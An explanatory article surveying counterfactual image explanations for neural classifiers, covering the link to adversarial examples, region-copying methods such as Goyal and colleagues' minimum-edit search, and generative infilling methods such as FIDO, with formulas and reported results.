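# Visual Counterfactual Images: Changes Imposed by a Generative Model or Edit Rule, and Changes the Classifier Learns Itself

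## What a counterfactual image is and why unrestricted pixel changes fail

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. A counterfactual image is a version of a picture changed so that the classifier assigns it a different class, called the target class, which the user chooses in advance. For example, a radiologist might ask how an X-ray would have to look for the classifier to change its diagnosis, and would receive an altered X-ray to compare with the original. Researchers make these images because people can compare two pictures but cannot directly interpret the millions of numbers that make up a trained network.

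The usual definition of a counterfactual explanation comes from a law journal article, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). In their example, a bank tells a customer whose loan application an algorithm turned down that their income was £30,000, and that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Many changes to the application might have reversed the decision, so Wachter and colleagues chose the smallest one. Borrowing from the philosophy of counterfactuals, they described it as the "closest possible world" in which the decision is different.

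A counterfactual explanation describes the model and need not be true of the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief but is no evidence of trustworthiness. Similarly, if a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then even though snow does not make a husky a wolf, a good counterfactual image of a husky adds snow and leaves the animal unchanged.

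### The definition as a search

In the notation common for images, the definition becomes a minimisation:

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; \lambda\,\ell\big(f(x'),\,t\big) + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the original image, written as a list of $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and $x'$ is a candidate for the changed image. The classifier gives $x'$ the scores $f(x')$, and $t$ is the target class. The loss $\ell$ is close to zero when the classifier confidently assigns $x'$ to the target class, and it grows as the scores shift toward other classes. The distance $d$ measures how far $x'$ is from $x$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much distance is acceptable in exchange for a better score. Wachter and colleagues raise it step by step until the classifier assigns $x'$ to the target class.

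Papers formulate the same trade-off in different ways. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, weight both terms. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, fix a budget $\epsilon$ for the distance and look for the image within that budget that the classifier most confidently assigns to $t$.

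Gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, can solve this problem. Because the network is differentiable, a computer can calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each pixel value increases. The computer then changes all the pixel values slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Training follows the same steps but adjusts the network while the images stay fixed.

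The choice of $d$ matters much more than the choice of optimiser. Wachter and colleagues showed this on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, coded as 0 or 1. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. With plain Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared changes), the search returned students whose race was 0.3 or −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Dividing each change by the typical spread of its variable brought the grade averages back into an ordinary range. The search produced these impossible students with only three variables to change, and a modest photograph has about 150,000 pixel values.

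### What the search finds among raw pixels

Other researchers had already run this search on images, for a different purpose. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ such that the classifier assigns $x + r$ to a chosen class, while keeping all pixel values in their legal range. They succeeded on every image they tried. In one figure, AlexNet, a leading network of the time, classified a set of photographs correctly before the change and classified them all as ostriches after it. The changed photographs are hard for a person to tell apart from the originals. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary digital image if it was measured on the 0-to-1 scale used elsewhere in the paper.

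An image like this is an adversarial example, because the change is too slight to alter the true class but still changes the classifier's prediction.

A little arithmetic shows why the search ends up there. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a standard input size, has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values. Add the smallest possible step, 1/255, to every one of them, and the Euclidean length of the change is

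$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 1.52.$$

Nobody would see this change. Turning a single pixel from black to white is already a larger one, with length $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. Adding a white square of 10 by 10 pixels to a black background has length 17.3. By this measure, a recognisable change to the object, such as a different ear or a longer beak, is far larger than a faint haze over the whole picture.

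The haze is also enough to change the classifier's answer. Augustin and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained network on a version of the ImageNet photo collection with a few broad classes. It classified 96.6% of the test images correctly. When they altered the images to make it fail, using changes of Euclidean length up to 3.5, accuracy fell to 0.0%. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, a length of 3.5 is about 2.3 brightness steps per value. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 images, accuracy fell from 96.2% to 0.0% at length 0.5, which is also about 2.3 steps per value.

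*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of how tiny pixel changes can have a large effect on a classifier's score. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is $w^{\top}x$. Suppose every value shifts by the same small amount $\epsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The score then rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values. The rise grows with $n$ even though each value moves by only $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 1/255$ and $n = 150{,}528$, it is about $590\,m$, the same as changing 590 values of weight $m$ from 0 to 1.

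Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the trick to carry over. They replaced the weights with the gradient and took a single step,

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big),$$

where $J$ is the loss for the correct class $y$. With $\epsilon$ the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, this changed the answer of GoogLeNet, another strong network of those years.

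Whether a small pixel change fools a classifier depends mainly on the change's direction. Random noise raises the score in some places and lowers it in others, and these effects mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. Defences have been a research field ever since, but networks are still vulnerable, as the title *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

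When Augustin and colleagues searched for a counterfactual image on an ordinarily trained network, the network's confidence in the target class immediately rose sharply. The image was useless as an explanation because it showed fine-grained noise and no feature of that class.

The noise may still be a faithful explanation, in the sense that it shows what the classifier relies on. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. For a model that simple, the worst possible change of a given size per pixel can be read off the weights, so it reflects exactly what the model uses. This change raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, and they remark that a person would not readily see any connection between the pattern and the difference between a 3 and a 7. Deep networks may be in the same position. Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples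 exist, but one account is that classifiers pick up patterns that predict the class in the training data and that people do not use. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) credits this account to Ilyas and colleagues. If it is right, the noise is faithful, but it is not a meaningful change, meaning one that a person can see and would connect with the target class.

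### Whether an adversarial example is a counterfactual

The attack algorithm *DeepFool* (2015) looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Wachter and colleagues called its result "a counterfactual by a different name", but thought it differed in two ways. Attack researchers use distance measures that spread a change over many variables, whereas a good explanation alters few. The changed images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not belong to any possible world. They added that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could better characterise that space.

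Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. Attacks that alter a single pixel often succeed, so altering few variables does not make a change explanatory. Adversarial images also keep working after someone prints them and photographs the print, so it is odd to call them impossible. In their view, generating counterfactuals and generating adversarial images are formally equivalent, and the difference is whether the variables mean something to people, as income does to a loan applicant and the green value of one pixel does not.

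Freiesleben argues convincingly that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are not equivalent. A classifier that is always right has no adversarial examples, because an adversarial example must be misclassified. It still has counterfactuals, since the nearest image to a given 3 that it labels a 9 will be a real 9 that looks much like the 3. Freiesleben also explains why the same search so reliably finds misclassified inputs when run on a real classifier. Training images of different classes lie far apart, and the vast space between and around them contains no training data. The nearest point with the target label is almost certain to lie in that empty region, where the classifier is extrapolating.

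An adversarial example satisfies the formula because it is valid, meaning that the classifier gives it the target class, and very close to the original. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, therefore list a third requirement, that the changed image must look like a real one. They call this plausibility; realism is the plainer word.

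### Two other neighbours: saliency maps and real images

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of an animal on a sofa "cat", and someone asks why the label wasn't "dog". An adversarial example adds invisible noise to the photograph so that the classifier labels it "dog". A useful counterfactual image keeps the sofa and lighting the same but changes the animal, for example by giving it a longer muzzle and hanging ears.

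A saliency map leaves the photograph unchanged and highlights the pixels that most influenced the classifier's answer, perhaps those on the muzzle. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that such maps show where the evidence is but not what matters about it. In a brain-scan example from Oueslati and colleagues, a doctor who can see that the classifier responds to the tumour region still does not know whether the tumour's shape, size or texture decided the diagnosis.

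Another option is to search a photo collection for the nearest real image that the classifier labels as a dog. This guarantees realism, but the image will show another animal in another room, so many things will differ at once. Freiesleben illustrates the problem with a loan applicant whose explanation is a fictitious applicant with a higher salary and a different gender. Gender may have played no part in the decision, but the applicant will still read it as a cause. Real images of the other class can still supply parts for a counterfactual. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) describes several methods that look for regions of such an image to replace regions of the original.

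### Narrowing the search

If a free search over pixels gives noise, one remedy is to restrict the changes a method may make. The set of allowed changes is the method's edit space. A rule can define this space, for example by requiring every change to be a patch copied from a real photograph.

Most methods rely on a learned model of what images look like. Pixel values drawn at random practically always give static, so realistic images fill only a thin part of the space of all pixel values. This part is called the data manifold. A generator is a model trained on images so that its output stays near the manifold. Many generators produce an image from a latent code, a list of numbers much shorter than the list of pixels. Three families of generator are common in this literature.

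- A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell its output from real images.
- An autoencoder compresses an image into a latent code and rebuilds the image from it. A variational autoencoder also makes the codes follow a simple probability distribution, so that a code drawn at random should give a plausible image too.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time. It can start from pure noise or from a photograph under partial noise, and it ends with a clean picture.

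Oueslati and colleagues write that GANs are often unstable to train, that variational autoencoders tend to produce blurry images, and that diffusion models have become the standard choice.

Staying near the manifold helps with realism, but an image can look entirely real and get the target label without showing any feature of the target class. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) cites several studies that found adversarial examples on the manifold itself, some of them made with generators.

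The other remedy still allows any pixel to change but uses a robust classifier, one trained to keep its prediction under every small pixel change up to a stated size. Invisible noise within that size should then no longer change the prediction, so a search must make larger changes to reach the target class. Augustin and colleagues chose this route because they wanted the classifier itself to learn which changes are meaningful, rather than have a generator impose them. A classifier trained this way usually loses some accuracy on unaltered images, and its counterfactuals explain the robust classifier rather than the ordinary one somebody may already be using.

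Each remedy puts the decision in a different place. Who decides which changes count as meaningful: a rule, a generator or the classifier?

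## Copying regions from an image of another class

One way to keep changes meaningful is to allow only pieces of real photographs. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a seabird "crested auklet", and a user asks why it didn't answer "red-faced cormorant". The user can take a photograph that the classifier does label "red-faced cormorant" and look for the piece that would most change the answer if it replaced part of the first picture. For one such pair, Goyal, Wu and colleagues found in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) that this piece was the beak. They call the original picture the query image and the photograph from the target class the distractor image. Most later work on copied regions builds on their method.

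### The edit as a formula

The copying happens inside the network rather than among the pixels. Goyal and colleagues use a convolutional network, which processes an image in layers. Its later layers produce coarse grids, and each cell of a grid holds a list of numbers, called features, that describe the image around that spot. They split the network at the last of these grids. The first part, a feature extractor $\phi$, turns an image into the grid, and the second part, a decision network $g$, turns the grid into a log-probability for every class. The whole classifier is therefore $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$. In their bird classifier, which uses the standard VGG-16 design, the grid has 7 by 7 cells with 512 features in each.

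An edit overwrites one cell of the query's grid with one cell of the distractor's. If $x$ is the query and $x_d$ the distractor, the edited grid is

$$F^{*} = (\mathbf{1} - a) \circ \phi(x) + a \circ P\,\phi(x_d).$$

The gating vector $a$ has one entry per cell, which is 1 where the distractor's features replace the query's and 0 where the query's features stay. The permutation matrix $P$ reorders the distractor's cells, so any cell can move to any position. The operation $\circ$ multiplies every number in a cell by that cell's entry in the vector.

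Copying all 49 cells would simply turn the query into the distractor. The task is therefore to reach the target class $t$ with as few replacements as possible, which Goyal and colleagues call the minimum-edit counterfactual problem:

$$\min_{P,\,a} \; \|a\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad t = \arg\max_{k}\, g_k(F^{*}), \quad a_i \in \{0,1\}, \quad P \text{ a permutation matrix}.$$

This has the same form as Wachter and colleagues' definition, with the number of replaced cells as the distance. Every edit brings in a full cell of features from a real photograph, so the counterfactual cannot be a faint change spread over the whole picture.

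### Searching for the fewest edits

There are $49 \times 49 = 2{,}401$ ways to replace one cell and about 2.8 million ways to replace two, so an exact solution soon becomes impractical. Goyal and colleagues therefore use a greedy search. They try all 2,401 single replacements, run the decision network on each edited grid, and keep the replacement that gives the target class the highest log-probability. They repeat this from the edited grid, skipping edits already made, until the target class outscores the original class.

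With a randomly chosen target class, a bird picture took 7.4 edits on average, or about $7.4 \times 2{,}401 \approx 17{,}800$ runs of the decision network. The feature extractor, which makes up most of the network's layers, has to run only twice, once per image. The whole search took 1.85 seconds per image on one graphics card. The greedy search can miss a shorter solution because it chooses one edit at a time and may pass over two cells that matter only in combination.

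The number of candidates grows with the square of the number of cells, so a 14 by 14 grid has 38,416 per step. Goyal and colleagues therefore offer a continuous relaxation, which uses gradient descent instead of testing every candidate. It allows the entries of $a$, and those of each row of $P$, to be any non-negative numbers that add up to one. They compute both from unconstrained variables with the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one. A cell can then be a blend of several, so a penalty on the entropy of these numbers pushes each of them towards zero or one. On the birds, the relaxed search chose the same edit as the exhaustive one in 79.98% of cases, and on average it reached 92% of the target-class probability that the exhaustive search found.

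### What the edits show

The results are easy to interpret on handwritten digits. In one example, a stroke from a 4 replaces empty background to the left of the query digit, and the combined image looks like a 4. In another, the horizontal stroke of a 5 replaces the upper curve of a 3. Digits took 2.67 edits on average, and characters from the Sanskrit part of Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, took 1.46. Birds took 7.4 edits for a random target class, as above, and 5.3 for a species with similar attributes. Even 7.4 edits replace only about 15% of the grid.

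The explanation may depend on which distractor photograph is used, and that choice is arbitrary. When Goyal and colleagues swapped the distractor for another photograph of the same class, the first edit fell on the same query cell 78% of the time, compared with 42% when they changed the target class. The selected cell therefore depends more on the pair of classes than on the particular photograph.

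The method also helped to explain mistakes. The network misclassified one photo of a red-winged blackbird, in which the red wing patch was barely visible, as a bronzed cowbird. With the correct class as the target, the search copied in a red patch from a photo of another red-winged blackbird.

Differences in pose cause the clearest failures. In one pair, the distractor's long legs replaced the query bird's head; Goyal and colleagues suggest this may have served to turn the bird's shape around. In another, the search seems to have correctly picked the neck for recolouring, but the combined picture looked wrong because the two birds stood differently. The rule can move a cell anywhere but cannot rotate, stretch or reshape its contents. According to the bird dataset's body-part annotations, both selected regions lay on a bird 97% of the time but showed the same part only 20% of the time. Goyal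 and colleagues present the 20% as a sign that the network has learned bird parts without being taught them. It also means that in the other 80% of edits, the user is not comparing matching parts, such as one beak with another.

### Teaching people to tell birds apart

Goyal and colleagues tested whether their explanations could teach people to recognise birds. In each session a participant learned two species, labelled Alpha and Bravo, from nine training pictures and then classified five test pictures from memory. The conditions differed only in the feedback after a wrong answer in training. Some participants were told only that they were wrong, some also saw a Grad-CAM saliency map, and some also saw the pair of regions from the counterfactual search. The 26 participants, all graduate students in machine learning, completed an average of 6.2 sessions each.

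Mean test accuracy was 78.77% with counterfactuals, 74.29% with Grad-CAM and 71.09% with neither. Goyal and colleagues hoped for this order, but the statistical support is weak. The advantage over no explanation reached a confidence level of 87%, below the usual 95%. The advantage over Grad-CAM reached only 51%, so chance alone would produce a gap of that size about half the time. On a test of five pictures, that gap is less than a quarter of one answer. Goyal and colleagues call for further study of this comparison. The difference was larger among the nine people with no background in machine learning, who scored 72.4% with counterfactuals and 61.7% without explanations, but that group is very small.

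The participants also saw whole photographs with boxes drawn on them, so they could have learned from anything in the picture. Wang and Vasconcelos (2020) raised this objection in *SCOUT* and darkened everything outside the selected regions in their own study. Even then, such a test measures how well people learn to identify birds, and they would still do well if an explanation pointed to an excellent field mark that the network barely uses.

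### The classifier never sees a finished picture

Goyal and colleagues write the edited grid as $f(I^{*})$, the features of an edited image $I^{*}$, but the search never produces such an image. The decision network assigns the target class to a grid that mixes cells from two photographs. The pictures in the paper, such as the digit with an added stroke, are composites that Goyal and colleagues made afterwards by laying one highlighted region over the other, and they describe them as visualisation. They report no test of whether the full classifier would assign the target class to these composites, so their validity as counterfactual images is unproven.

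The edited grid can differ widely from the edited picture, because each cell draws on more than the matching patch. In VGG-16, a cell of the last grid can draw on a square 212 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide, although the middle of the square usually counts most. A "beak" cell copied from the cormorant therefore carries traces of the cormorant's head and surroundings, while the untouched cells next to it still carry traces of the auklet's beak. Perhaps no photograph would produce that mixture. If so, the decision network is extrapolating, much as Freiesleben described for adversarial examples, and we may learn little about real birds from its answer.

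In reply to doubts about faithfulness, Goyal and colleagues argue that their method is "faithful by design". They contrast it with earlier work by Hendricks and colleagues, in which a separately trained model writes the explanation in words and may not reflect what the classifier does. Their own explanation comes directly from the network under study. This answers the concern that a second model could bias the explanation, but it doesn't address the mixed grid. The decision network's output does change, but in response to a grid that the feature extractor might never produce.

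Turning features back into a picture takes an additional method. Farid and colleagues list Goyal's method together with *IMAGINE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) as work that restricts the set of image manipulations, although *IMAGINE* doesn't copy regions. It starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the classifier gives the chosen class and the features at four layers match those of one reference photograph. Only each feature's mean and spread over the whole picture have to match, so objects can move or change pose. A small second network, trained on patches of the reference, sharpens the detail. The full classifier scores the finished picture, but Wang and colleagues keep the reference's own class by default because they aim to make varied pictures rather than explain decisions.

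Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, do aim at explanation. They write that images from region copying are often hard to interpret and, citing two earlier papers, that the methods frequently fail to converge. Their alternative treats the boundary between two classes in the classifier's feature space as a mirror. It moves the query's features straight towards their reflection on the other side, and a trained network generates an image for each point on the way. At first they penalised images that differed much from the original, but the network learned to produce adversarial examples. They replaced the penalty with one that ties distances between images to distances between features. The method produces a complete image, but its appearance now depends on the trained network.

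### Matching a beak with a beak

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, kept the copying and tackled the mismatched parts. They add a second network $u$ whose features are similar for cells that show the same body part. The match between query cell $i$ and distractor cell $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(u(x)_i \cdot u(x_d)_j / \tau\big)}{\sum_{k} \exp\big(u(x)_i \cdot u(x_d)_k / \tau\big)},$$

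which is close to 1 when $j$ resembles $i$ far more than the distractor's other cells do. The constant $\tau$, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the formula favours the best match. Each step of the search then picks the edit with the highest value of $g_t(F^{*}) + \lambda \log s_{ij}$. The weight $\lambda$, set to 0.4, determines how much a good match counts against a gain for the target class.

When the bird classifier itself served as $u$, the two cells of an edit showed the same part only 10.1% of the time. The figure was 22.0% with a network trained on general photographs without labels, and 22.2% with a detector trained on annotated bird parts. Vandenhende and colleagues explain that the classifier learns to separate different kinds of beak, so its features don't group beaks together. The idea that a beak should replace a beak therefore had to come from outside the classifier.

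Their second change was to offer cells from several distractor photographs at once, so that a suitable part in a suitable pose is more likely to be available. More photographs mean more candidates, so they first rank all pairs of cells by $s_{ij}$, which is cheap to compute, and run the decision network only on the best 10%. Their measurements on birds with VGG-16 separate the effects:

| Version of the search | Regions near an annotated part | Same part in both regions | Edits | Time (seconds) |
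|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 54.6% | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| With part matching | 52.1% | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| With several distractors | 65.6% | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| With both | 69.2% | 36.0% | 3.8 | 10.82 |
| With both, best 10% only | 68.5% | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

The original method's 8.3% is lower than the 20% that Goyal and colleagues reported in a set-up that picks classes differently and takes distractor photographs at random. Part matching alone raises the 8.3% to 22.0% but lengthens the search from 5.5 edits to 6.8, because the best match is often not the cell that changes the classifier's output most. The additional photographs more than offset this increase in edits. Even the full method shows the same part in only about a third of its edits.

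Vandenhende and colleagues also call their explanations faithful, because the second network never affects the class that the classifier gives to an edited grid. That is true, but the second network does affect which edits get tried, since it removes 90% of the candidates before the classifier scores any of them. As a result, the user may never find out if the classifier would respond strongly to a wing pattern on a bird's belly.

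In a teaching test with 25 paid online workers and 155 pairs of species, accuracy was 80.5% with the new explanations and 76.7% with Goyal's, both limited to one edit and one distractor. The gap was wider, 82.1% against 64.3%, on image pairs that Vandenhende and colleagues had selected because their method matched parts better there. The first comparison is fairer because this selection favours their method.

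A matched pair of regions may not show which attribute of the part mattered, since two wings can differ in both colour and pattern. Vandenhende and colleagues therefore added a step that names the most important attribute. The named attribute was one that separates the two species in 74.5% of cases, compared with 67.0% when the step used Goyal's regions.

### Restricting which cells may change

Wang and Vasconcelos replaced the exhaustive search with a heatmap for each of the two photographs. A region scores highly if it counts towards the photograph's own class, counts little towards the other class, and makes the classifier confident. On VGG-16, with a 14 by 14 grid, their method processed 26.5 images per second, against 0.02 for Goyal's search. It is faster because it doesn't edit anything. It shows the user two highlighted regions without checking that exchanging them would change the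 classifier's answer.

*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* applies the same edits to misclassified pictures, with the correct class as the target. The method chooses which cell to replace by dimming the features around each cell in turn and measuring how far the classifier's score falls. It replaces the cell that has the largest fall with a similar cell from one of 20 correctly classified pictures, and repeats the process until the classifier predicts the correct class.

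Edits can also be made without a distractor photograph. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes edits that write a learned concept into the cells. In its example, a network labels a street scene "driveway" with 69% confidence. Replacing the features for "road" with those for "building" changes the label to an outdoor apartment building, though with only 22% confidence. Replacing the building with an aeroplane then gives "runway" with 57%. In both cases, removing the old concept without adding a new one leaves the label unchanged. Like Goyal's edits, these change features, so the classifier never receives an altered photograph.

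Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, restrict the edits further. They object that Vandenhende's method can match two similar cells that have nothing to do with the bird, so they outline the animal in both photographs with a segmentation model, which separates an object from its background, and allow edits only inside the outlines. They first try the query cells that count most towards the current class. The gains are modest. With VGG-16, the average number of edits fell from 3.9 to 3.8 on birds and from 6.6 to 5.9 on dogs. The share of bird edits with the same part in both regions rose from 35.3% to 36.5%, but with ResNet-50 it fell from 30.2% to 29.1%. Zhang and colleagues also gave the segmentation model the annotated body parts as hints, and the scores rely on the same annotations.

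The larger problem is that confining edits to the object's outline excludes some correct edits. In the digit example, the correct edit replaced empty background with the stroke of a 4, and giving a bird a longer crest or tail also requires changing the background. The restriction can also hide faults in the classifier. If a classifier relies on snow to tell wolves from huskies, a search confined to the animal cannot reveal that.

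## Removing a region and letting a generative model fill it in

Copying regions limits every edit to what the other photograph contains. Another option is to erase part of the picture and have a generative model fill it in to suit the surroundings, which is called infilling or inpainting. The edit space then consists of all pictures that match the original outside the erased region and look plausible inside it. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) used infilling to find which parts of a picture a classifier depends on. The method is called FIDO because it fills in the region that a random process has dropped out.

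### Treating a region as unseen

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "goose". One way to test whether the head matters is to cover it and measure how far the score falls, but the result depends on what covers it. Earlier methods by Fong and Vedaldi and by Dabkowski and Gal used a flat average colour, a blur or random colours. The training images included no geese with grey patches over their heads, so the score may fall because of the patch itself. Chang and colleagues argue that a classifier's behaviour on such unnatural inputs is ill-defined and can't support an explanation.

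They ask instead what the classifier would answer, on average, if it had not seen the region. Let $x_r$ stand for the pixels in region $r$ and $x_{\setminus r}$ for all the others. For a class $c$,

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[\, p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\,\big].$$

The method samples possible contents for the region according to how likely each is given the rest of the picture, runs the classifier on every completed picture, and averages its probabilities for $c$. Statisticians call this marginalising over the region. If the average stays high, the classifier can assign $c$ a high probability without the original head, given the rest of the photograph.

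Nobody knows the true distribution of possible contents for the removed region, so a generator has to approximate it. Chang and colleagues used a GAN that Yu and colleagues had already trained to fill holes in photographs. The classifier therefore always scores a complete picture, whereas in Goyal and colleagues' method it scores only a grid of mixed features.

### Searching for the region

A mask $z$ has one entry per pixel, 1 where the original pixel stays and 0 where the generator's pixel replaces it. With $\hat{x}$ for the picture that the generator completes from the remaining pixels, the infilled picture is

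$$\phi(x, z) = z \odot x + (1 - z) \odot \hat{x}.$$

Dabkowski and Gal had proposed two questions to ask about such masks. The smallest deletion region is the smallest region whose replacement makes the score for the class collapse. The smallest supporting region is the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is replaced. As quantities to minimise, they are

$$L_{\text{deletion}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, s_c(\phi(x,z)) + \lambda \|1 - z\|_1 \big], \qquad L_{\text{support}} = \mathbb{E}\big[ -s_c(\phi(x,z)) + \lambda \|z\|_1 \big].$$

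The score $s_c$ is the log-odds of the class, $\log p - \log(1-p)$. The second term counts the replaced pixels for deletion and the surviving pixels for support, and $\lambda$ sets how much each pixel costs. (The paper prints the two penalties the other way round, which contradicts its own definition of the mask and is presumably a slip.)

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has $2^{50{,}176}$ possible masks. FIDO avoids searching through them by giving each pixel $u$ its own probability $\theta_u$ and drawing masks at random, with an independent coin flip for each pixel:

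$$q_\theta(z) = \prod_{u} \text{Bern}(z_u \mid \theta_u).$$

Chang and colleagues call these probabilities dropout rates, after a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. At each step, the computer draws a small batch of masks, the generator completes the pictures, the classifier scores them, and gradient descent shifts the rates towards masks that did well. A coin flip has no gradient, so they calculate one from a smooth approximation. All rates start at 0.5, and after 300 steps, which take about a minute on one graphics card, they form a map of how much each pixel matters. To prevent speckle, the method learns the rates on a coarser 56 by 56 grid and penalises differences between neighbours.

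The deletion maps contained more stray marks away from the object. Chang and colleagues suspect that the deletion objective is too easy to satisfy. Lowering the score for "goose" only requires raising the score of any of the other 999 ImageNet classes, and adversarial examples show that there are many ways to do that. Raising the score of one particular class is harder, so they used the supporting region in their remaining experiments. Filling in the image with a generator evidently doesn't rule out adversarial solutions by itself, since the search can still pick a mask that happens to confuse the classifier.

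### Does a better infill give a better map?

Chang and colleagues compared six infills on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, with a ResNet as the classifier. They drew the smallest box around the important pixels and measured it in two ways. The Saliency Metric, which Dabkowski and Gal had proposed, crops the picture to the box, enlarges the crop and classifies it again:

$$\log \max(a, 0.05) - \log p(c \mid \text{crop}),$$

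where $a$ is the box's share of the picture. A low value means that a small box is enough for a confident answer. The localisation error is the share of images in which the box fails to match one that a person drew around the object. A match requires the area the two boxes share to exceed half of the area they cover together.

| Source of the box | Saliency Metric (lower is better) | Localisation error |
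|---|---|---|
| FIDO, mean colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| FIDO, blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| FIDO, random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| FIDO, average of nearby pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| FIDO, variational autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| FIDO, GAN | −0.021 | 57.0% |
| Dabkowski and Gal's method | 0.076 | 47.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.433 | 41.9% |
| Fixed box in the centre | 0.414 | 46.9% |
| Box drawn by a person | 0.392 | 0.0% |

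The GAN gives the best Saliency Metric in the table but the worst localisation of the six infills. Chang and colleagues' explanation is that their map picks out a few informative pixels, sometimes in the background, while people draw large boxes around whole objects. This is plausible, since a map that covers only a bird's head lies entirely inside the box around the bird and still fails the overlap test. In another comparison, the GAN's maps had the smallest share of important pixels outside the human-drawn boxes. For a photograph of a tench, a kind of fish, the map highlighted part of the surrounding net, which a box around the fish isn't meant to capture.

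The Saliency Metric isn't strong evidence of faithfulness either, because it rewards small boxes directly. A fixed box in the middle of the picture, chosen without using the classifier, scores 0.414. Of the six versions of FIDO, only the one with the GAN scores better.

A further test replaced pixels in order of importance and counted how many it took to lower the score by a given proportion. FIDO with the GAN needed the fewest, on 1,533 images. However, the same GAN supplied the replacement pixels in the test, so the method was tested with the same kind of infills it had used to make its maps. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this but note that FIDO with the autoencoder or with nearby pixels also beat the cruder infills. The advantage therefore isn't limited to one GAN, though the test may still favour maps made with smooth, natural-looking infills. The Saliency Metric avoids this problem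 because it involves no infilling.

FIDO's search over random masks and the GAN both matter. On 1,000 images, Fong and Vedaldi's older search with the GAN had a Saliency Metric of 0.535 at best (lower is better), FIDO with a blur had 0.763, and FIDO with the GAN had −0.092.

Chang and colleagues concede that the quality of the explanation is limited by how well the generative model captures what belongs in the removed region. They expect this limit to ease as generators improve. Their preferred question relies especially heavily on the generator, because it keeps a small region and has the generator fill in most of the image.

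A better generator can also make a region look less important than it is. To compare infilling methods, Chang and colleagues erased random pixels from 1,000 photographs and checked how confident the classifier remained in the original class. The GAN and the autoencoder did best. This measure makes sense for scattered gaps, but if the gap is where a bird's beak was, a good generator paints another beak. The classifier's confidence then hardly falls, and the beak looks unimportant even if the classifier relies on beaks.

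### Why this class rather than that one?

FIDO has no target class, and it outputs a saliency map, which can't show how the goose would have to look for the classifier to label it a swan. It uses the infilled images only to score masks.

FIDO fills the gap without regard to any alternative class. White, Ngan and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination*, consider this a basic fault. Drawing on philosophical work on causal explanation, they hold that an explanation must show why one thing happened rather than a specific alternative. They add that an uninformative infill may resemble the original too closely, so that the region's contribution looks smaller than it is, and that FIDO does not score each region's contribution.

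CLEAR Image takes the infill from a picture of the chosen class. For a chest X-ray with fluid around the lungs, a GAN produces a healthy version of it. The method divides both X-rays into the same segments, replaces every combination of up to four segments in the diseased X-ray with their healthy versions, and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a logistic regression, a simple formula that predicts the classifier's probability from which segments are healthy. On the X-rays in the study, replacing one segment was enough to change the classification to "healthy" in 17% of cases. Two were needed in 30%, three in 24% and four in 24%. In the remaining 5%, four were not enough.

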